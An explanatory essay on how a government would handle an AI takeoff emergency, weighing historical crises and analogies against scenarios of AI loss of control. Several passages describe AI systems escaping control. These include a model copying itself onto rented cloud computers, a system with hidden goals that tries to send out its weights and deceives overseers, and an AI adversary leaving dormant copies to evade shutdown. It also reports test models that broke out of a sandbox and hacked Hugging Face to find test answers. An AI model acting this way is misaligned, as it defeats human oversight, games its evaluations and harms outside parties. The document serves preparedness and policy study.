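# How an AI takeoff emergency would differ from past government crises

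## What is an AI takeoff emergency, and how is it said to differ from past crises?

An AI takeoff emergency is a situation in which artificial intelligence is improving much faster than before, forcing a government to make grave decisions within days or weeks. Ministers might have to order a company to switch off its best model, cut the power to a data centre, warn the public or call a rival government. People preparing for such an emergency study past ones, such as pandemics, cyberattacks and the financial crisis of 2007–08. They disagree about how much they can learn from these cases, because an AI emergency might differ in its speed, in the kind of opponent a government faces and in several other ways.

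### When a situation counts as a crisis

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) defines a crisis as a serious threat to the basic structures or core values of a community that requires leaders to make vital decisions in little time and under great uncertainty. This definition, taken from work in the 1980s, is standard in political science. Leaders may be uncertain about what is happening now as well as what will happen next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, the operators misread a warning signal and applied the remedy for a fault the plant did not have. This made the problem worse, and because they could not see why it persisted, they applied the same remedy again.

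In a crisis, unlike a disaster, people can still limit the harm. A crisis also depends on perception. Experts may warn about climate change or pension deficits for decades, but there is no crisis in this sense while most people and politicians feel no need to act now. In *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*, Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024) suggest calling many such problems "creeping crises" or "wicked problems" instead. Their practical reason for using the word strictly is that most countries have laws that shift power to the national executive in a crisis, which gives a government that likes such powers a motive to call problems crises.

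The definition covers crises with any kind of cause. Boin and his co-authors apply it to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Fukushima meltdown, the financial crash and Brexit. An AI emergency can therefore meet the definition even if its cause is unlike that of any earlier crisis.

### Takeoff, frontier developers and loss of control

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. Researchers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI systems do more of that work, each generation helps build the next one sooner, and the gains compound. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, describes this as a way to compress years of progress into a much shorter time.

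The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which its science office published in June 2026, includes a scenario called "Take-Off". In it, automated AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI also does a large share of AI research in two of the other scenarios, but a shortage of computing power and good data holds back progress. Automated research therefore leads to a takeoff only if its gains overcome these bottlenecks.

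A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In 2023 the British science office GO-Science used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. By that definition, a company whose models stop improving can drop out of the category as other companies' models advance.

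Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, but requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and explicitly includes cases in which people give up control passively. People can lose control this way without any system resisting them, and there may be no particular day on which they lost it.

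The term has been loose enough to cause trouble, since it now appears in a California statute and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI safety organisation went through 130 works and found that some definitions took in failures of present-day systems while others covered only very advanced ones. It drew 12 concrete scenarios out of that literature and sorted them by how much harm they did and how hard the harm was to interrupt. Three degrees came out:

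- Deviation causes some harm, but less than US agencies require before they treat an event as a national one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

A takeoff emergency mostly falls in the middle degree, because a deviation is a problem for a company and its customers, and extinction would leave no government to make decisions. During an emergency, officials may not know which degree they are facing.

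A takeoff emergency can happen without a loss of control over AI. A small group might use AI to seize power, or someone might use it to make a pathogen or attack computer networks.

### What falls outside the term

Most AI failures are ordinary incidents that require no decision from a government minister. For example, if a coding assistant deletes a customer's database, the customer restores a backup if there is one.

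Slow disruption lies outside the term for a different reason: even when it is grave and nobody knows how it will end, ministers have months or years to respond. In the UK Government's "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI pushes unemployment to recession levels by 2030, only half of the people it replaces find new work, and large protests follow. The AI systems mostly do what their operators want.

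The boundary of an emergency is less clear for loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts "gradual disempowerment" as one form of it, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to switch it off or the ability to agree to do so. That would be loss of control without an emergency, at least until someone tried to switch the AI off.

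"Take-Off" describes an even stranger case, in which the leading system has acquired hidden goals and already runs critical infrastructure. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to send its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The system is good at deception, and the people in charge, who are racing a rival country, dismiss the concern. By the political scientists' definition, this would not be a crisis until officials believed the memo, because nobody with power would perceive one before then.

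### A model that copies itself

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from a frontier developer's systems onto cloud computers, which are data-centre machines that anyone can rent over the internet. Officials believe this has happened and have to settle who can detect the copy, which agency is responsible, whom to consult and what legal power could stop it. The scenario is useful for planning because these questions can be asked without forecasting how likely the event is.

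Detection depends heavily on the developer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that current methods rely on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A government would probably hear of the copied model from the company that had lost it. The study also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so the company would have to judge whether this was a matter for the head of government or for its own security team.

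It is also unclear which agency should take the call. In the United States, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would be the natural choice to handle an intrusion into rented computers. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI group, and that experts thought the group could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure. In Britain, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in February that the National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk, while loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate register kept by the science department.

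Officials would first consult the developer, who knows best what the model can do, and the cloud company whose machines it is using. If those machines are abroad, officials would also consult another government. Mengesha and colleagues want officials to check before any crisis whether they have working relationships with all of them.

The legal question has been studied most closely. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut off an escaped AI system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. If the private firms involved would not act on their own, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would first have to find the right building, which might well have its own generators. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running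 on backup power. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify, which is close to the case of the copied model. In Britain, the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to a September 2025 judgement by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, cited in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

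### The five claimed differences

Five reasons to distrust the comparison with past crises recur in work on AI emergencies, though some appear only as features of a scenario rather than as explicit arguments.

- There is no precedent and no plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a proposal for China, calls these risks "novel and unprecedented", and Gruetzemacher finds that very little existing work deals with what to do once a system is already out of control.
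- Private firms hold the technical knowledge. This follows from what Somani and colleagues found about detection, since a government that relies on the developers' tests and monitoring knows only what the developers have noticed and passed on.
- Capabilities might jump within days. The UK Government warns that complete automation of AI research could lead to the "sudden" arrival of systems that vastly outperform experts. It does not say how sudden, and "within days" is the claim at its strongest.
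- The adversary might be an AI system. Gruetzemacher describes an intelligent opponent that adapts to the response and works against it, for example by leaving dormant copies on other devices and starting up again when officials relax their measures.
- The advisers might be AI systems too. In "Take-Off", people "almost always rubber-stamp AI recommendations they struggle to fully understand". That passage is about working life in general; the claim applies it to ministers and their staff.

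These claims concern preparation, who holds the knowledge, speed, the opponent and the source of advice. If a copied model is at large and there is no plan, officials lose the first hours arguing over who is in charge. If the knowledge is in private hands, they must ask the company that made the mistake how serious it is. A jump in capabilities could make an assessment of the model wrong within days. An AI adversary might read the order to shut it down and move to other computers. The analysis a minister receives might come from a model closely related to the one that escaped.

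Any of the five could be true while the others were false. For example, a government could rehearse for years and still depend on one company for every technical fact. The five also differ in how much a government can change them. Officials can write a plan in a few months, and a legislature can compel companies to share their test results, but neither can do much about how an escaped system behaves.

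### Plans that already rest on the comparison

The comparison with past crises matters because plans for AI emergencies already build on it. Gruetzemacher's stages of response closely follow a US government guide to computer-security incidents, which runs from preparation through detection and containment to recovery. For accidental loss of control, he adds automatic circuit-breakers modelled on stock-exchange trading halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness to advise the US government. The Chinese proposal that calls the risks unprecedented nonetheless builds on the emergency-management system that China has had since the early 2000s. Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding by Chatham House, a London institute, that governments put together their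 response networks during, not before, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. They take this as a reason to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now.

Legislators have borrowed a familiar tool, the duty to report serious incidents. A California law has imposed this duty since January 2026 and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act since August; New York's duty takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues object that each of these laws assumes the authority receiving the reports can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage.

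Exercises also borrow from past crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a mock US National Security Council has to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers one in which 119 participants faced a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that the companies are doing something similar for themselves.

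If the comparison is wrong in some important respect, all of these will contain the same error. This can happen even when the two emergencies are of the same kind. From 2008 to 2020, Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk, and the government prepared for one. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the government had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

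## When does a difference make a past crisis a poor guide?

A past crisis is a poor guide when it differs from the new one in something that a lesson from it depends on. For example, a plan to find more hospital beds helps with either influenza or COVID-19, but a plan that tells people to stay at home once they feel ill works much less well against COVID-19, because people without symptoms can spread it. Whether influenza was a good guide to COVID-19 therefore depends on the lesson, and comparisons between past crises and an AI emergency also have to be checked one lesson at a time.

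### How an argument from a past case works

Paul Bartha describes the usual form of an argument from analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Two cases are similar in some known respects, and the first has a further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. In arguments from history, that feature is often that a particular action works. For example, quarantine slowed the last epidemic and this epidemic resembles it, so quarantine should slow this one.

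Bartha argues that some similarities and differences have no bearing on an analogy's conclusion. He therefore rejects, as a general rule, the advice often found in textbooks that every similarity makes an analogy stronger and every difference makes it weaker. One of his examples comes from British negligence law. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in the bottle, because the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would do harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the drink beforehand. In 1941 a court extended this principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had made a lift collapse. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and in fact knew about the defects. It was irrelevant that a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger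 beer is.

Philosophers of science have tried to specify when a difference between two cases matters for inferring from one to the other. In 1966, Mary Hesse required a causal link between the features the cases share and the feature being inferred. She also required that the cases have no known difference in the properties or causal relations essential to the original case. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch says more simply that a prediction carries over if the differences between the cases are irrelevant to it. He counts a feature as irrelevant if it makes no causal difference to the outcome against a given background.

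A difference between a past crisis and a new one matters if it affects something the lesson depends on. To test for this, planners have to work out why an action helped in the past, list what had to be true for it to help, and check whether those things would be true again. The first step is usually the hardest, since historians may agree about what happened and still disagree about the cause. A lesson that fails the test might still be good advice, but planners would need a reason other than that past crisis to follow it.

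### A worked example: the direct line

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had added to the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis. A planner might conclude that governments should open a direct line to the other side in an emergency. Such a line helps because each side can quickly find out what the other is doing and agree on terms before anyone acts on a mistake.

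For this to work, someone at the other end has to understand the message, be able to reply, and have authority over whatever is causing the danger. The two sides must want to avoid some of the same outcomes, or they will have nothing to agree on. The caller also needs a reason to believe the other side's promises, such as being able to check them or knowing that breaking them would hurt the other side.

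If the emergency is an AI takeoff in a rival country, the other side is again a government, with leaders who can talk and who have plenty to lose. A phone call to them is just as useful when the danger comes from software, but two other differences matter somewhat. If a private company runs the model, the rival leader may promise a pause that the government cannot quickly enforce. Promises are also harder to check, because a pause in training is much harder to see from above than the missile sites that American planes photographed in Cuba. A direct phone line would still be worth having, if only to learn that an alarming event was an accident.

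Now suppose the other side is the model that copied itself onto rented computers. Officials could probably talk to it, if they could reach it at all, because language models can hold a conversation. But one copy may have no authority over the others, and officials may have little idea what the model wants. If it promises to delete itself, they have no good way to tell a deleted copy from a hidden one. The Cold War therefore gives almost no reason to bargain with an escaped model. Anyone who favours trying it would need evidence about how such models behave.

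The lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis can still be useful if officials call someone other than the rogue model. The cloud company that owns the computers can answer the phone, controls the hardware and presumably does not want a rogue model on it. If the company breaks its word, a court can punish it. Much the same is true of a friendly government that has the computers on its territory. Planners might therefore sensibly keep a list of night-time phone numbers for data-centre operators.

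### What leaders do with the past

Officials under pressure rarely take an analogy apart like this. The Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) because they thought careless use of history had contributed to several American policy failures. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), they found that debates about a new situation tended to jump straight to what to do. When people did mention history, they usually made a simple comparison with something they remembered.

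They suggested some exercises to slow this down. Staff first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone brings up a past case, staff list the similarities and differences between it and the present one. May's rule of thumb was that a group that cannot name at least three of each should keep talking. They also suggested asking what new evidence would change a presumption, which they called Alexander's question.

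In the case of the copied model, officials might know that the developer has found a copy on a rented computer. It would be unclear how many other copies exist. Officials might presume that the copies will stop running once the cloud company closes the account. That presumption probably comes from experience with ordinary hackers, and writing it down gives someone a chance to question it.

May's rule is useful for making people stop and think, but it cannot measure how well two cases match. All three listed differences could be trivial, and the list could omit one that makes the lesson inapplicable. People still have to apply the test of relevance to the list.

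A bad analogy does not always lead to a bad decision. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May faulted President Truman for drawing false analogies but supported his initial decision to send troops to South Korea in June 1950. The success story in their book is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and questioned the ones they used.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how comparisons with the past affected American decisions about Vietnam. Officials likened Vietnam to Korea, to the Munich agreement of 1938 and to Dien Bien Phu, where the French army lost to Vietnamese forces in 1954. Khong thought Korea most influenced the decision to intervene in 1965. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist advance, but also that China might join the war if the Americans pushed too hard, which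 was a reason to escalate gradually.

Houghton (1996), in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations*, tested whether officials give up on analogies when they think a situation is completely new. The case was the crisis that began in 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. Many of those involved thought that nothing like it had happened before, but they still drew on a wide range of past cases, both to understand what was going on and to propose solutions.

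Houghton later wrote a book about the same crisis, and Middle East Quarterly's review of it, *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006), sets out the main analogies. President Carter's advisers readily remembered two recent uses of force. In 1975 American forces had recaptured the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia, which released the crew, and in 1976 Israeli commandos had raided Entebbe in Uganda to free hostages. North Korea's seizure of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 was a precedent for diplomacy, which alone had got the crew back, but the advisers remembered a drawn-out negotiation that had done nothing to deter later attacks. The Iranian students feared a repeat of the 1953 coup, in which American and British intelligence had helped to restore the shah.

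Carter chose a rescue, which failed in April 1980. The hostages' location mattered for this lesson. At Entebbe they were at an airport, so the Israeli planes could land close to them, whereas the American embassy in Tehran stood in the middle of a large city far from the sea. The American planners knew this and planned to use helicopters that would stop at a desert airstrip, but the mission collapsed there after several of them broke down.

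How much the analogies influenced Carter is open to dispute. The reviewer in Middle East Quarterly thought Houghton had not explained why a president reluctant to use force would follow the *Mayaguez* precedent, given that Americans had died in that operation. Houghton argues that analogies changed what officials wanted to do, and did not merely justify choices they had already made. Lynch (2002), in *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis*, found this persuasive for the hostage crisis, but thought Houghton was less successful at building a general theory of how much analogies matter.

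Leaders also have a political reason to use analogies. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) found in three studies, with a total of 4,444 participants, that appeals to historical analogies increase the American public's confidence in leaders' foreign policy decisions. A leader could gain this confidence even when the analogy is poor.

An analogy can also hide a judgement that its user would struggle to defend openly. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* gives the example of people who compare the war in Ukraine with Czechoslovakia in 1938. They are in effect judging the differences unimportant, including Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. That view may be reasonable, but it is much harder to defend than the bare statement that Ukraine is another Munich. In an AI emergency, a minister who says "this is like COVID" would be making the same kind of judgement,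 perhaps without noticing.

### Earlier attempts to rate past cases against AI

A few researchers have compared AI with past cases more systematically. An early attempt is MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, which the AI safety organisation published in 2013. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities. MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look at how policymakers had handled events that resembled the invention of AGI. They settled on six features that would make a past case informative:

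- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people all over the world.

The 2008 financial crisis was the closest match among the cases that Sinick examined in any detail. The match was far from perfect, because financial crises were nothing new, preventing this one would have required coordination mainly within the United States, and it was not a matter of life and death for most of the people in charge. But it hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick thought some of the reasons for this failure could apply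 to AI. Powerful people had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters, and no agency had been responsible for some of the risks. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would handle AI risk successfully.

The other cases did worse:

- **Climate change** gave policymakers too little personal incentive, because most of the harm would fall on poor people in poor countries. Sinick also expected far less damage from it than from AI.
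- **Geomagnetic storms**, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a risk. The highest estimate he found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 crisis had cost Americans about $13 trillion.
- **Smallpox** was only somewhat similar. Its eradication took difficult global coordination, but the disease had been around for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it.

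MIRI warned that these were initial findings from too few cases to support any confident conclusion. Sinick's account of the financial crisis relied on a single book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Sinick looked at cyberwarfare, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the Cuban Missile Crisis too briefly to offer even what MIRI called "initial thoughts".

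MIRI's purpose also differed from an emergency planner's. It wanted to predict how hard policymakers would try and how well they would do, so the size of the threat and their personal incentives were important. Those features matter less for many practical lessons, so a case that is a poor match overall can still be useful for one of them. For example, power companies may get only a short warning of a geomagnetic storm, and how they pass it on could be instructive even if the storm does little damage.

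Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for RAND, came closer to testing individual lessons. He compared AI with four technologies that governments or researchers had tried to control. These are the features he thought most relevant to governing them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
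| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field as it was in the 1970s, and Vermeer warns that the threat has changed since then.

Vermeer does not say which technology AI resembles most, because that depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and hardware that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks turn out to be minimal, the looser arrangements of the internet may be enough. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he suggests genetic engineering as a model, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules. He thinks governments should be wary of repeating what they did with encryption, when the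 United States tried to restrict exports and failed to stop the software from spreading.

Each of these suggestions depends on AI sharing a particular feature with the past case. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on things inspectors can find, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Vermeer writes that the nuclear model will be of limited use if AI has no comparable physical assets.

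Vermeer makes a similar point about pauses in research. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause held in universities and in industry. They were a fairly small community and broadly agreed about the risks. AI researchers had no such agreement when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, and many signatories ignored it. Vermeer thought this might change if an incident made the danger obvious to the public.

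*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. These works cover the early development of the technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Little of this concerns what a government should do within days, but the objections to the nuclear analogy also apply to emergencies.

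The works she reviewed mention many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is largely software, which is hard to detect, so it is difficult to verify that a country is keeping an agreement. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also develops faster and less predictably. After Hiroshima, most people agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but experts and governments disagree about the risks of AI.

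Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because it gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry between powerful states, as well as policies to copy. For example, one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed. In the AI version, countries would refrain from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their systems.

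In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the works in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. AI proposals that lock in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. But the plan also makes ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss, because it shows that statesmen once seriously considered giving up control of such a powerful technology.

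This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. Pietsch similarly distinguishes analogies that help people form concepts from those that support predictions, and only the second kind has to pass his test of irrelevant differences. But Hatz goes a little too far when she says that these uses do not rely on similarities. The warning from the Baruch Plan is a prediction about how a rival would react, so it holds only if today's rivals have similar reasons for suspicion. The concept of mutual sabotage also becomes a prediction once a government relies on it to hold a rival back. A minister can therefore take ideas freely from the nuclear age, but has to test each one before acting on it.

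### Too few cases, and how people choose them

Some historians doubt that this kind of exercise can work at all. An essay from the think tank FPRI (2016) argues that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities, so applying lessons uncritically is futile or even harmful. The number of differences alone is not a serious problem, as the ginger beer and the lift show. The essay also objects that historians rarely agree on a single interpretation of the past, and this is harder to answer. If they disagree about why an action worked, planners cannot be sure which features of the situation it depended on.

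More cases would help to settle such disagreements, but there are very few, as several works in Hatz's review acknowledge. Nuclear weapons are a single case, and nobody can rerun the 1940s to see whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a different American proposal. The historical record may also be biased. Hatz suggests that because AI is developing so quickly, the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

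The choice of cases is another problem. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, which is a sensible way to check popular arguments but a poor way to learn what usually happens. Chatham House's cases, the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, are all famous because they did so much damage. People write fewer books about emergencies that officials dealt with quickly, so planners can easily miss what went right. People may also choose a case because it supports what they already want to do.

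Planners can test a lesson by stating it first and then looking for cases in which it failed as well as cases in which it worked. They can also use cases that differ widely from one another. If the same action helped in a bank run, an epidemic and a cyberattack, its success probably does not depend on anything peculiar to one of them. But all the cases could still share a feature that an AI emergency would lack, such as human opponents or several days to think.

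The main reply to the sceptics is that officials have no better guide than the past. Donato quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". Without explicit analogies, officials would have to rely on intuition, which is also based on the past. Donato cites the decision researcher Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is simply experienced people recognising that a situation resembles one they have seen before. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that nobody should trust intuition in an environment without stable regularities, and an AI takeoff can fairly be described as such an environment.

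An official who relies on intuition is therefore still using a small, biased sample, and one that colleagues can't inspect. Colleagues can at least challenge a written comparison. If a memo recommends negotiating with an escaped model because negotiation worked in 1962, someone can ask how anyone could tell whether the model had kept its promise.

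## Is there really no precedent and no plan?

People who call an AI emergency unprecedented may mean that nothing like it has happened, that governments have no plan for it, or that existing plans are untested. If nothing like it has happened, officials have no past case to learn from. If only a plan is missing, they can still write one. An untested plan may contain mistakes that nobody discovers until the emergency.

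### A software emergency without a plan

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It guessed weak passwords and exploited flaws in widely used software. Morris does not seem to have wanted to do damage, and the program deleted no files. But he had misjudged how often it should copy itself onto a machine that already had it, so copies piled up until the machine was too slow to use. The usual estimate is that the Morris worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within roughly a day, though nobody counted them.

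No organisation had the job of responding. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the worm apart overnight, and by the next morning Berkeley had posted a first patch. Distributing the patch was harder, because it would normally have gone out over the network, which the worm had clogged, and many sites had disconnected themselves for safety. In the early hours a friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it sat undelivered for more than a day.

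Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, so there would be someone to call next time. Other organisations set up their own teams. When another worm spread in 1989, the teams coordinated badly, and the following year they formed an international association, FIRST.

There is therefore precedent for a program that spreads by itself faster than people can organise, and some of what responders learned in 1988 applies to an escaped AI model. The people who understood the problem worked in many different places and had lost their usual means of contact, so they needed a standing team and a way to reach people that did not depend on the affected network. Experts could again be scattered and unable to reach each other if a model were loose on rented computers.

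Such a quick recovery is less likely in an AI emergency. The worm was a small program that did the same thing everywhere, so programmers who had read it knew what it would do next. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a capable model could change its methods once a patch came out. The internet of 1988 was also small enough that many of the people who ran it knew each other.

There is now a closer precedent. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it. In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two models in an environment without internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI apparently learned of this only about a week later, when Hugging Face described the break-in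 publicly. The damage was small, and the two companies dealt with it. The incident is a precedent for models escaping and their developer noticing late, but no government has yet faced a model that spreads widely and works against attempts to stop it.

### Leading when no plan fits

Even if an AI emergency were unlike anything before it, officials would not be the first to face something new. In *Managing Crises* (2009), Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who studied crisis management at Harvard, distinguished routine emergencies from true crises. A routine emergency can be enormous, but responders have met its kind before, so they have trained people, the right equipment and a plan that more or less fits. Florida's hurricanes are usually routine in this sense.

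In a crisis, something important is new. It may be the scale, as when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, or the cause, as when SARS appeared in 2003. Familiar events can also combine in ways nobody planned for. Japan had prepared for earthquakes, tsunamis and reactor accidents, but in 2011 all three happened at once.

Howitt and Leonard argue that routine emergencies and crises call for different leadership. In a routine emergency, an experienced commander recognises the situation and gives orders down a chain, and practice makes the response fast and precise. The same habits are dangerous in a crisis, because the commander may mistake a new situation for a familiar one. Leaders should first notice that the situation is new, then bring together people with different kinds of knowledge and work out more than one option. They should treat their choice as provisional and watch whether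 it works. Responders can still use their routine skills in an improvised response.

Much of the work of responding to the model that copied itself onto rented computers would be routine for someone. Cloud companies close accounts every day, and investigators know how to preserve a disk as evidence. But nobody has much experience judging whether closing one account would change how the remaining copies behave. Officials could leave the routine jobs to the people who normally do them and gather a more varied group for that judgement.

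Novelty alone is therefore a weak reason to set the past aside, since leaders have repeatedly faced new kinds of crises and researchers have studied how they coped. But to improvise, leaders need time and a way to tell whether their last action helped. They might not have the time if a model acts within minutes, or be able to tell what helped if it hides what it is doing.

### What governments have written down

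A playbook is a plan that sets out who decides, who acts and with what authority, and that the people named in it have rehearsed. By late 2026, the United States, Britain, the European Union and China each had parts of one.

Two years earlier, the American government had very little to guide it. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, from 2024, examined three scenarios to find gaps: a model escapes after its developer has handed it much of the company's AI research, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, the paper considered how the federal government would notice the threat and what it could then do. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees fear what is coming but do not know whom in government to tell. The National Preparedness Report, the federal review of how ready the country is for disasters,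 did not mention AI. The paper recommended a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside AI companies as they are in nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called it an ambitious foundation but found that it left open how agencies would carry it out and what authority they would have. CNAS wanted the government to write contingency plans for particular scenarios so that policy could change quickly. It also wanted AI companies to help update the incident-response playbooks of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead on AI risks across the government.

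Much of what the United States now has in place dates from the months after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, lawmakers were complaining of an "ad-hoc" AI strategy, according to *As AI models break free* (Tucker, 2026). That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. On 29 September, the large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that called for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

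Days later President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), the director of national intelligence leads it, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted a charter. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that it started with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

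NIST, NSA and CISA published the most concrete document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the same week. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should, for example, find and restrict any channel through which a model could copy its own weights, build a way to stop agents quickly, and run drills. They should also assume, when designing their security, that agents will often find and exploit its weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called this the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where companies test models.

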